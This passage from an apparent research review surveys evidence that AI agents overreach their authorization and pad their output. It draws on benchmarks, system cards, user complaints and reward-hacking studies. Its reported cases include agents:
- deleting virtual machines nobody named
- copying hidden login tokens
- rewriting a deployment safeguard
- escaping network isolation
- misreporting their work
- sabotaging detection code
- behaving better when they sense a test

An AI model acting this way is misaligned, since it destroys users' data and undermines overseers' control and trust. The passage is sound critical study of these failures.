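How often agents exceeded the necessary scope also depended on the kind of task. When a task changed a single contained object, such as a branch or a build file, they did so in 14 to 38 percent of runs. For changes to live services and their infrastructure, the rates were 60 and 77 percent. Ji and colleagues explain that such changes go through shared settings, where even a small edit can affect other services.

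### Everyday tasks

Agents also overreach outside software work. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, covered ten areas of work and private life, including travel, finance and health care. They developed 286 tasks, called AuthorizationBench, from 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions.

Each task specifies what counts as finishing and which actions the user has not authorized. In one task, the user asks the agent to work out why a program won't compile and to consult a forum. The agent posts some of the user's sensitive code in a forum reply, then reports the correct fix. This run counts as both completed and out of bounds. Every task can be completed without an unauthorized action, and a simulated user answers any questions the agent asks.

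The researchers ran four models in three harnesses, each at two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2 percent of runs. Rates for individual combinations ranged from 10.5 percent (GPT-5.6 Sol) to 26.6 percent (GLM 5.3). A model scored the runs, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with 97 of its verdicts on authorization. The rate among completed runs was 19.1 percent, so success at a task is almost no indication of whether the agent stayed within its authorization.

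Of the 286 tasks, 118 contain malicious instructions planted by a third party, so the 19.2 percent doesn't measure overreach alone. Excluding them probably wouldn't lower the rate. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents exceeded their authorization in 17.6 percent of runs with planted instructions and in 23.5 percent of runs with ordinary pressures, such as an unclear scope or a permitted method that was inconvenient.

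Neither more reasoning nor higher stakes made agents much more careful. The rate in AuthorizationBench was 19.3 percent at low reasoning effort and 19.1 percent at high effort. In FixedBench, raising GPT-5.4 mini's effort through four levels cut needless edits by about four percentage points, which is within the margin of error.

Agents acted about as often when the stakes were high as when they were low. In AuthorizationBench, they took the unauthorized action in 17.9 percent of runs when it would cause direct harm and 20.8 percent when it would not. In UnderSpecBench, they acted in 65.5 percent of runs on contained systems and 64.0 percent on shared ones.

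Agents that asked the user before finishing exceeded their authorization less often, but the evidence that asking causes restraint is mixed. In AuthorizationBench, they exceeded it in 14.0 percent of runs, compared with 21.6 percent for the rest. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and area of work. But agents may ask more often when a limit is easy to notice, and they might have respected such a limit without asking.

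UnderSpecBench allows a closer comparison because it tests the same model in two harnesses. Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8 percent of runs in OpenAI's own Codex harness and in 10.5 percent in OpenCode. It overreached in 32.6 percent of runs in Codex and 32.2 percent in OpenCode, so asking three times as often did not reduce overreach. The share of runs with a correct and properly limited action was lower in Codex, at 15.5 percent compared with 25.3 percent. The agent seems to have asked some of the extra questions instead of completing tasks it could have done properly.

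### The effect of the harness

The three harnesses that Qu and colleagues class as permissive (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI) had overeager rates of 5.4 to 27.7 percent with the three models they all ran. OpenHands, which the researchers describe as asking before it continues, had rates of 0.2 to 4.5 percent with the same models. Its agents also completed 74.8 percent of tasks, slightly more than agents in the other three harnesses, so its lower rates did not come from doing less.

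The gap cannot be due to people refusing permission when OpenHands asks, because Qu and colleagues had turned off confirmation requests in all four harnesses so that the agents could run unattended. It must have another cause, such as the standing instructions that OpenHands gives the model or the point at which OpenHands ends a run.

*SNARE*, which tests the same four harnesses, gave the opposite result for OpenHands. The table compares the overeager rates for one model, Sonnet 4.6.

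| Harness running Sonnet 4.6 | OverEager-Gen | SNARE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 19.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 11.2% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 11.0% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 42.8% |

The two tests differ in their scenarios, but a change in scoring probably explains much of the reversal. OverEager-Gen counts only forbidden outcomes listed in advance, while SNARE also counts any run in which the agent adds or deletes a file without being asked to. This catches harmful deletions that nobody predicted, but also changes that a user would have accepted, as the paper acknowledges. An agent that habitually leaves a scratch file behind could therefore do well on OverEager-Gen and badly on SNARE.

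SNARE reports that the choice of harness explains 56 percent of the variation that its statistical model accounts for, the choice of model explains 21 percent, and particular pairings of the two explain the remaining 23 percent. AuthorizationBench found more variation between models than between harnesses. Average rates ranged from 18.1 to 19.7 percent across its three harnesses and from 15.4 to 23.7 percent across its four models. A harness can clearly change what a given model does, but these results don't support a general ranking of harnesses or the claim that the harness generally matters more than the model.

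### From test rates to everyday rates

SNARE found overeager behavior in 19.51 percent of its 10,000 runs. AuthorizationBench's figure of 19.2 percent is close, but the match is a coincidence, because the two tests use different tasks and count different things. Neither figure means that agents overreach in a fifth of everyday tasks.

SNARE is designed to find situations that provoke overreach. It runs each combination of harness and model 500 times. It reserves 360 of those runs for the 24 types of overreach, with 15 runs for each type. It can use the other 140 on whichever kinds of scenario have most often produced overreach so far. It also adds pressure to each scenario, such as a tight deadline or files that might tempt the agent.

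Some requests include an added sentence such as "Feel free to clean up anything else." Under Lim and Neo's rules, this widens the mandate, but SNARE's list of forbidden outcomes stays the same.

A simple example shows how far such a test can depart from everyday use. Suppose 95 of every 100 ordinary requests give an agent little occasion to overreach, and it does so in 2 percent of them. In the other five, it overreaches 60 percent of the time. Its everyday rate is then

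$$0.95 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.60 = 0.049,$$

or about 5 percent. A test that draws half its runs from each kind of request would measure 31 percent for the same agent. The SNARE paper accordingly describes its figures as elicitation rates, meaning how often the method can provoke the behavior, and not as prevalence.

Forbidden outcomes were no more common in later rounds than in earlier ones, which suggests that the choice of scenarios, the added pressure and the broad scoring rule contributed more to the high rate than the adaptive search did.

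The other benchmarks also use selected cases. AuthorizationBench starts from cases that people thought worth reporting, UnderSpecBench makes most of its requests vague, and FixedBench's main test contains no bugs that need fixing. None of these tests measures how often such situations arise in real work, which a developer would also need to know to estimate an everyday rate.

Some features of the tests lower the rates instead. OverEager-Gen and AuthorizationBench miss any overreach that isn't on their lists. AuthorizationBench also limits each run to 35 steps and about five minutes, so it can't detect problems that develop over a long project.

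Both Qu and colleagues and Ji and colleagues turned off confirmation requests, which removes a chance for the user to stop an action. This may matter less than it seems, because Claude Code users approve 93 percent of the requests they see, according to Anthropic figures that Ji and colleagues cite.

### What the tests can't show about training

All the models in these benchmarks had finished training, so none of the comparisons varied the reward. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that needless edits come from reinforcement learning on tasks that nearly always require a change. Ji and colleagues similarly argue that rewards for completion favor acting over asking. Neither team trained a model to test its explanation. Both explanations fit the earlier calculations, though, and Shen's experiment showed that a task reward can teach a small model to break limits.

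Other stages of training could produce the same habit. If the coding sessions that a model imitates during fine-tuning almost always end with a change to the code, the model may learn to end its own sessions that way before any reward is involved.

Comparisons between models don't settle the question either. Kimi K3 edited files in response to questions far more often than GPT-5.6 Terra did. Moonshot's suggestion about long tasks might explain this, but so might many other differences between the two models.

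Sonnet 4.6 was overeager in 1.1 percent of its OverEager-Gen runs in OpenHands and 27.7 percent of those in Claude Code. The model had the same training in both harnesses, so the reward can't be the source of the difference. The comparison doesn't show how much that training contributed to either rate.

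## Observations of deployed systems

When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the Kimi team (2026) warned that the model may make decisions the user didn't expect if it encounters a small problem or an unclear request. The team called this "excessive proactiveness" and attributed it to training that emphasized long, difficult tasks.

The explanation is plausible. A model that stops at every small ambiguity won't finish a task that runs for hours with nobody watching, so a reward for finishing favors a model that resolves ambiguities without asking. Moonshot also knows what went into the training and has little reason to invent a fault in its own product.

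Still, this is informed testimony rather than an experiment. Moonshot didn't report how often the behavior occurs or how K3 compares with a version trained on fewer long tasks. It also didn't specify which part of the training was responsible. A model can learn from long tasks by imitating examples as well as by earning rewards, so the long tasks could be the cause even if the reward played little part. Moonshot advises stating explicit limits in the agent's standing instructions. That probably helps, although K3 broke such a limit in 13 of Lim and Neo's 100 audits.

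### GPT-5.6 in OpenAI's own work

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in the same month, with a large version called Sol and two smaller ones. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for the release, reports that the new model went beyond users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5 had.

To compare the two models, OpenAI took real coding sessions from its staff, cut them off partway and had each model write the next turn. Running the commands could have damaged working systems, so another model, with access to the code as it stood at the time, simulated the computer's responses. When a judge had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose Sol's simulated one 42 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if the two were indistinguishable.

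A monitoring model then read each model's reasoning and graded its conduct from 0 to 4. Most of the misconduct was mild, such as overstating confidence. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. Level 4 covers actions that are part of a broader plan at odds with what people want. OpenAI had not seen Sol take any such actions.

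Sol took more level 3 actions than GPT-5.5 in the simulation, and OpenAI saw a similar increase when it monitored real internal use. The absolute rate was low, at about one flag per 740 tasks in a later simulation (73 flags at level 3 or above across 54,218 tasks).

In two cases, Sol took actions that served the user's task but that the user hadn't authorized. In the first, a user authorized Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them where it looked, so it picked three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that someone's unsaved work might be gone. In the second, a user had asked Sol to keep a remote job running. When the job couldn't read its files, Sol searched hidden folders for saved login tokens, copied them to the remote machine and restarted the job.

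OpenAI attributes the problem to the model being too eager to finish and interpreting its instructions as allowing anything that nobody has clearly prohibited. It suspects that Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings explains part of the increase. Standing instructions to persist could also make the problem worse, so training isn't the only influence. In simulated ChatGPT conversations, however, Sol misrepresented whether it had completed its work about 30 percent less often than GPT-5.5.

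None of this identifies the reward as the source of the persistence, since Sol and GPT-5.5 differ in many other ways.

### What changed with GPT-6

Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above on the same 54,218 tasks on which Sol had received 73. If the two models were equally prone to such actions, a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons. Milder flags fell from 19.46 to 13.62 percent of tasks. However, Astra searched for login credentials, a type of overreach, more often than Sol did.

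OpenAI also tested the models in simulated workplaces with email, web browsing and sales software. It wrote ambiguous instructions and set up confusing permissions to provoke mistakes, but left a safe way to finish every task. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, instructions about when the agent must stop and get the user's approval. Users get this policy by default.

| Unwanted outcome | Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
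|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorized message to outsiders | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Private data sent out | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy cut Sol's overall rate by more than half without retraining. Astra's rate without the policy was lower than Sol's with it, and adding the policy to Astra made little difference.

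In a separate test, OpenAI started each run just after the agent had hit a barrier, such as a denied-access error. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64 percent of runs and Astra in 19 percent. The situations were mostly low-stakes, and OpenAI ran them without the controls that might have stopped many of these attempts in real use.

*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the largest gains came from tests resembling a recent security incident. One test tempted models to attack a decoy system during a hacking exercise, and the attack rate fell from 55.4 percent for Sol to zero for Astra. The essay puts the gap in the workplace tests at only two- to threefold, which matches the results with the default policy. This smaller gap is probably the better guide to ordinary use, but it is still a substantial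 improvement.

Astra may also have behaved better partly because it recognized the tests. Its reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6 percent of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. OpenAI repeated the comparison on only the tasks where neither model showed this awareness, and Astra still received about 57 percent fewer level 3 flags. Those tasks could still include some that a model recognized as tests without writing so in its reasoning.

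The reward may well have contributed to the improvement, since OpenAI's training penalized cheating and unauthorized actions, much as Shen's penalty did for a small model. But the company made changes throughout training, from the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning, and did not report the effect of each. The results do show that a more capable agent does not necessarily overreach more.

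Clearer limits reduced unrequested action when the UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra on difficult hacking exercises. Internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, but every outside system was simulated. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they contained a more explicit ban. Astra sometimes suspected a simulation, which makes it harder to predict what it would do to a real target.

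Some of Astra's remaining failures in coding look much like Sol's. One user asked it only to debug duplicate notifications, but Astra found a secret token in a running service's settings and used the token to read Slack messages as that service. In another case, a user asked for an emergency release from an unreviewed branch. A safeguard allowed only code from the main branch to go live, so Astra rewrote the safeguard to allow an exception.

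OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over its alignment results and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models performed about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in the workplace simulations. In two tests, though, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), also records more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognized it was in a test, which makes the good workplace results somewhat less reassuring.

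Users seem less pleased than the test results suggest. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes mostly negative feedback and argues that the model often drifts from the task because it is so good at pursuing what an AI grader would value. This is one observer's impression, with no measured rate. However, OpenAI's workplace tests count harmful outcomes, so they may not capture harmless work that nobody wanted.

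### Complaints in real coding sessions

AI developers' reviews cover their own staff, who may not use agents as customers do. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects, all made public by the programmers. The study looked for episodes in which the programmer objected to something the agent had done. GPT-5.4 read every session and proposed 29,896 such episodes. A second pass discarded those without enough support in the conversation, leaving 16,118. Two people checked 200 of these and judged 93 percent to be genuine.

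The researchers then had the model label each episode with one or more types of failure:

| Type of failure | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction or limit | 38.33% |
| Misread what the programmer wanted | 26.95% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% |
| Misdiagnosed the technical problem | 11.56% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.20% |
| Ran a malformed command | 2.87% |

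The 10.20 percent is a share of complaints, not sessions. It comes to about 1,640 episodes, or 8 for every 100 sessions. In some of these episodes, the agent took a question as permission to change the code, as in Lim and Neo's audits, and in others it expanded a narrow task with parts nobody had requested.

The largest category also contains overreach. For example, a programmer who wanted one database column to accept empty values got a full procedure for migrating the database. But it also contains the opposite fault, with agents that kept asking for confirmation after the programmer had told them to stop. Adding the two categories together would therefore exaggerate how often agents did too much.

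Most of the episodes only wasted effort and reduced trust. About 8 percent caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 of the 16,118 caused damage that was hard to reverse. In most of those 11, an agent crossed an explicit limit on its authority, for example by rewriting a project's history and deleting unsaved work. These figures are approximate because the model's severity labels matched the researchers' agreed labels only 64 percent of the time. The damage may also have been limited because the programmers were vigilant. In 91 percent of the episodes with a visible resolution, the agent fixed the problem only after the programmer objected.

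Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of complaints per message fell. A falling share of complaints involved overreach, while a growing share involved broken instructions and misreported work. Tang and colleagues suggest that rewards may favor working code and completed tasks because those are easier to measure than obedience to a programmer's limits. Their explanation fits the theory, but they had no access to the training and couldn't test it. The falling share of overreach is only weak evidence against the theory, because agents and users changed in many ways during those months. The data end before the release of Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6.

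The researchers recorded a cause for each episode as well as a type, but for two thirds of the overreach episodes the recorded cause was "scope overreach", which restates the failure without explaining it. The sample is also limited because programmers who publish their sessions are probably early adopters, and the researchers couldn't detect when a programmer silently undid unwanted changes.

### Reports that users post

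Overreach makes up a much higher share of public complaints. The website Reward Hacking in the Wild collects posts about misbehaving agents, mainly from GitHub and discussion forums. Its page *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 reports, of which a language model labeled 1,566, or 43.4 percent, as overeager. The label "destructive actions" applies to 17.2 percent, and one report can have several labels.

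The figures of 43.4 and 10.2 percent could both be correct, because the two sources use different definitions and, more importantly, people choose what to post. Suppose agents write faulty code 900 times and overreach 100 times. If users post about one coding error in a hundred and one case of overreach in ten, the public record will contain 9 errors and 10 cases of overreach. Overreach would then make up more than half of the reports but only a tenth of the failures. The collection also can't give a rate per task, because nobody counts the uneventful sessions.

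The labeling also adds uncertainty. The site publishes only reports that the classifier labeled with at least 0.9 confidence. If overreach is easier to classify than, say, flattery, this cutoff will inflate the share of overreach. The site carries a warning that these are reports, not verified events. A typical example from November 2026 is lasertiger's *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, a GitHub complaint about GPT-6 Sol that puts the cost at more than $10,000. It may be accurate, but a reader can't tell what the user asked for or what the agent had permission to do.

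Even so, the collection shows what kinds of failure occur. About 79 percent of the reports describe negligible or minor harm, and 3.4 percent describe severe harm. Only 6.0 percent are labeled "reward hacking", despite the site's name. The accompanying essay of the same title uses the term more broadly, to include overeagerness, on the grounds that training rewarded finishing a task more than respecting a safeguard. User reports can't test this hypothesis about training.

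*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a smaller catalogue by the evaluation organization METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR judged that 25 of the cases involved both overreach and deception. Because METR chose cases of deliberate disregard, this share is weak evidence of how often deception accompanies everyday overreach, where an agent often reports openly what it has done.

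### The deleted home folders

In mid-July 2026, shortly after the release of GPT-5.6, several users of OpenAI's Codex agent reported that it had deleted their files without permission. Ammon News reported in *OpenAI gives warning about potentially disastrous ChatGPT behaviour* (2026) that the investor Matt Shumer lost almost everything on a Mac and the engineer Bruno Lemos lost an entire production database.

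OpenAI confirmed "a handful" of cases in which GPT-5.6 deleted user files, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. The users had given the agent full access and turned off the sandbox, which limits the files its commands can change. The agent tried to change $HOME, a setting that holds the location of the user's personal folder, to point to a temporary folder. It then accidentally deleted the user's actual folder.

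An agent could accidentally delete a user's home folder by setting $HOME to a scratch folder for test files and later deleting whatever folder $HOME refers to. If the change applied only to the first command, $HOME refers to the user's real home folder again when the deletion runs.

OpenAI called this "an honest mistake", and the details mostly support that description. Wiping the folder didn't help with any task, so a reward for finished work would not have directly favored it. The failures OpenAI described also involved one specific setting, whereas a general disregard for limits would probably have caused more varied damage. But the explanation came from the company responsible, and it doesn't obviously account for what happened to Lemos's database, which wouldn't normally be in a personal folder.

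The mistake did so much damage because of the agent's permissions. Inside a sandbox, the same command would have failed or deleted only what the sandbox exposed. But the permissions don't explain why the agent issued the command. OpenAI responded by steering users toward safer permission modes and adding safeguards, which should limit the damage from such mistakes whatever causes them.

The reward could still have contributed indirectly. A careful agent would check which folder $HOME pointed to before deleting anything. If such a check rarely affects whether a training task succeeds, an outcome reward does little to reinforce it. Dong and colleagues saw three small models become more harmful when checking reduced their reward. Nobody has shown that this happened with GPT-5.6.

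A change in instructions is another possible factor. OpenAI had given earlier models extra cautious prompts to protect users' data, but for GPT-5.6 it relied on training instead. In OpenAI's tests, Sol was slightly worse than GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwriting users' data, but the two scored equally on a measure that also required finishing the task. The difference seems too small to explain the deletions by itself.

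A simple error, combined with full access, therefore best explains the deleted home folders. The deletions were unrequested, but they are weak evidence that rewards cause overreach. The case of the three virtual machines is stronger evidence, because Sol failed to find the machines the user had named and deliberately deleted others so that it could finish.

### Answer length in released models

Developers publish much less about verbosity. OpenAI's most useful figures come from HealthBench, a set of health questions, and HealthBench Professional, a version for clinicians. Graders check each answer against a list of points. Longer answers have more chances to score, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. On HealthBench, an answer loses 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and gains at the same rate below 2,000. On HealthBench Professional, the adjustment is 1.47 points.

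| Model | HealthBench: characters | Raw score | Adjusted | Professional: characters | Raw score | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 | 3,616 | 51.0 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 | 4,863 | 48.0 | 39.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 | 3,400 | 50.0 | 45.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 | 3,308 | 51.9 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 | 3,818 | 57.2 | 51.8 |
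| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 | 3,228 | 64.1 | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 | 3,185 | 68.2 | 64.7 |

GPT-5.1's HealthBench answers were 45 percent longer than GPT-5's. It had the highest raw score of all seven models but the lowest score after adjusting for length. A developer choosing by raw score would therefore have picked the wordiest model. A reward model with a length bonus creates the same incentive, although these figures are not evidence that OpenAI trained on such scores.

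Since GPT-5.1, answers have become 58 percent shorter on HealthBench and 35 percent shorter on HealthBench Professional. GPT-6 Astra has the highest raw score on the Professional questions, so brevity evidently didn't prevent good answers there. On HealthBench, the raw score fell by 7.3 points from GPT-5.1 to Astra. Some of the missing text may have been useful to readers, or it may have earned points without helping them.

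OpenAI advertises that GPT-6.2 does better work with fewer output tokens. Using fewer tokens lowers costs, but output tokens can include hidden reasoning, so users may not have less to read.

There is little public evidence on what causes verbosity in these models. The HealthBench figures cover one company and one subject, and they measure length without separating padding from useful detail. Without access to the reward models, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-5.1 wrote more because of a learned preference for length, its training examples or its default instructions, or which of these explains the later decline.

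The figures suggest that verbosity and unrequested action can change independently. HealthBench answers became 24 percent shorter from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, while severe overreach in coding became more common. Severe overreach then fell by half from Sol to GPT-6 Astra, while the length of HealthBench answers barely changed. The comparison is rough because health questions and coding tasks are very different, but it doesn't support the idea that shortening a model's answers will also reduce overreach.

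## What the two tendencies mean for safety

Most of the excess described so far only wasted people's time, but it still raises safety concerns. Long outputs could make human review less reliable, and an agent that acts on a guess could destroy something. Rising test scores could hide an increase in violations, and habits learned from a flawed reward could spread to worse conduct.

### Long answers and the people who check them

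People tend to trust a model's answer more when its explanation is longer, even when the extra length does not make the answer more accurate. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, where they asked 301 people to judge from a model's explanation how likely its answer was to be right. For 179 of them, the researchers varied the explanation's length and how confident it sounded.

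Higher confidence doesn't necessarily mean that people miss more errors. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with 125 high school graduates. Five groups of 25 saw different amounts of explanation. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1 to difficult exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Four of the eight were wrong, so the share of wrong answers accepted can be calculated from the published accuracy figures.

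| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Answer and full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Answer and summary of reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Answer and argument for it | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Answer and arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right, but their figures only partly support this. The full reasoning made people much more likely to accept right answers but barely changed how often they accepted wrong ones. With about 100 judgments of wrong answers per group, a difference of two to five points could be due to chance. Adding arguments on both sides seemed to help people reject wrong answers, so what the extra text says probably matters more than how long it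 is.

*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment in which 24 people checked a model's reasoning on 15 questions. They caught an estimated 25 percent of wrong answers when the text was short, 54 percent when it was medium and 31 percent when it was long. But there were only seven wrong answers across the three lengths, so some of the difference may come from the questions. The longest text had 150 words, which is brief for a chatbot.

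### Larger code changes

Programmers who review an agent's work may also lose attention as a change grows. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 developers to review a change to five short files. The first and last files each contained a different bug, and some developers saw those two files swapped. For one bug, the odds of finding it were 64 percent lower when its file came last. If half of reviewers would find that bug in the first file, only about 26 percent would find it in the last. Position made no difference for the other bug.

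An agent that edits several neighboring files can push the important one down the list of files to review. But smaller changes don't always lead to better review. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018), an experiment with 28 developers, splitting a large change into coherent parts reduced false alarms but did not help them find more real defects.

It is also unclear how much needless code agents leave for reviewers. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) examined 7,660 successful changes by 18 models. They undid one block of each change at a time, reran the task's tests, and counted the block as unneeded if the tests still passed.

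On SWE-bench Verified, a set of Python tasks, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer. But new or edited tests made up 61 percent of the extra edits, and documentation another 13 percent. In the agents' changes, 11 percent of the blocks of program code were unneeded, compared with 14 percent in the developers' changes. On DeepSWE, which has longer tasks, the figures were 20 percent for the agents and 22 percent for the developers.

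Tests can miss the purpose of a block of code, so Goel and colleagues also used a stricter check that compared how the program behaved with and without the block. By that check, the agents' code on SWE-bench Verified was 4.5 percentage points less necessary than the developers' code, so whether agents write more needless code than people depends on the check used. Of the agents' unneeded blocks that the researchers probed, 89 percent changed the program's behavior, for example by hiding an error on unusual input. A reviewer who skims such a block could approve behavior that nobody asked for.

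Reviewers seem to resist large changes. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites studies in which projects accepted agents' changes less often when they were larger. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that people exchanged 11.8 percent more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on code written by people. Part of the harm is therefore delay rather than missed errors. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that studies conflict on whether AI-written changes are larger than those written by people.

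Many changes may get no human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that, in projects that received changes from both agents and people, 57.63 percent of the reviewed changes written by agents had recorded reviews only from other agents. For reviewed changes written by people, 52.93 percent had recorded reviews only from agents. Some people may have read the code without leaving a comment.

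The evidence that length weakens review is therefore suggestive but mixed. None of these studies isolated the effect of length by padding the same answer or code change and measuring how many errors people missed.

### Guesses that can't be undone

Whether an agent should act on a guess depends partly on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose an agent is 95 percent sure which of two folders a user wants deleted, and asking would take two minutes of the user's time. If the user could restore the wrong folder in five minutes, guessing would lose the user 15 seconds on average, so it is the better choice. If the wrong folder held the only copy of eight hours' work, guessing would lose the user 24 minutes on average, so the agent should ask.

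Agents don't reliably make this distinction. Ji and colleagues found that agents acted about as often on shared systems as on contained ones. GPT-5.6 Sol deleted three virtual machines that the user had not named. A single command can also do a lot of damage, as when GPT-5.6 deleted home folders by mistake.

An agent can also do serious harm while pursuing the task it was given. Shen cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents, looking for solutions to a test, escaped their network isolation and got into other organizations' systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face.

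Such losses are rare per task, but heavy users give agents many tasks. OpenAI measured about one serious action per 740 tasks for Sol. At that rate, a programmer who gives an agent ten tasks a day, 250 days a year, could expect about three serious actions a year. At GPT-6 Astra's rate, the programmer could expect one or two. Some of these actions would be reversible. In the public coding sessions that Tang, Chen and colleagues studied, damage that was hard to reverse occurred about once in 1,900 sessions.

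These are rough figures, but the risk of irreversible loss has better support than the claim about review, because the losses have already happened.

### Scores that leave out violations

A benchmark that gives full credit for any finished run doesn't measure how the agent finished it. After training on the task reward alone, Shen's small model did more real work but also broke its limit far more often.

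Commercial models show signs of the same problem. Across 17 models on DeepSWE, Goel and colleagues found that models that solved more tasks tended to leave a larger share of unneeded code (a rank correlation of −0.59 between success and the share of needed code). But stronger models may also solve harder tasks, which could require larger changes that the tests cover less thoroughly. On SWE-bench Verified, the two measures were essentially unrelated. Goel and colleagues also cite a study in which maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed SWE-bench's tests.

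However, better scores don't have to bring more violations, as GPT-6 Astra's improvement on Sol showed. A high benchmark score doesn't reliably indicate either more or less overreach, which is a good reason to measure the two separately. Goel and colleagues recommend that benchmarks report the share of needed code alongside the success rate.

### From cheating on tests to wider misconduct

The most serious concern is that a model rewarded for one kind of bad behavior might learn others that nobody rewarded. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported this effect in a study led by Monte MacDiarmid. They told a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, either in invented documents or in its instructions, and then trained it with reinforcement learning on some of Anthropic's real programming tasks, where those cheats worked.

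The model learned to cheat and also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share its developers' aims. When researchers had it work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code about 12 percent of the time. Ordinary safety training on chat requests made its chat answers look well behaved, but the model still misbehaved in agent tasks.

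The researchers found that describing cheating as acceptable in the training instructions largely prevented the spread. The model still learned to cheat but became much less likely to misbehave elsewhere. This method is called inoculation prompting, and its success suggests that the wider misconduct came partly from the model learning to do something it had understood as wrong.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) replicated both results with Llama 3.3 70B. The experiments used 103 programming problems whose tests contained wrong answers, so a correct program would normally fail. The instructions included hints about cheats, such as ending the program before the tests ran. By the end of training, the models that learned to cheat did so in nearly every attempt.

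The researchers then tested for other misconduct, including blackmail to stop a monitoring system and framing a colleague for breaking financial rules. They averaged ten measures into one score. The five runs that learned to cheat without inoculation prompts scored between 0.25 and 0.36, clearly higher than before training. Runs with inoculation prompts scored about the same as runs that never learned to cheat.

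Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate the model before this training, using about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then described reward hacking favorably, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than without the documents. A model's stated views may therefore poorly predict how later training will change its behavior.

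Other attempts with open models have found weaker effects. In some, models learned to cheat reliably but showed wider misconduct only in certain runs or tests. In another, two large models trained on varied programming tasks often cheated but showed almost no wider misconduct. Jose and Stastny also cite a replication that found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. These results suggest that how far reward hacking generalizes depends heavily on the model and the training, although the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes it as highly generalizable.

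These experiments taught models to cheat on tests, often after telling them how, and none rewarded padding or unrequested action. Adding a paragraph or making a useful edit to a neighboring file is less obviously wrong than cheating, so rewarding it may be less likely to lead to sabotage. Knowingly breaking a stated limit looks more like cheating. The habits of Shen's model did carry over to new tasks of the same type, and a strong length penalty made another model overconfident, but neither result shows that the effects extend to malicious conduct. Researchers could check this directly by giving Shen's trained models the tests that Jose and Stastny used.

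### The value of initiative

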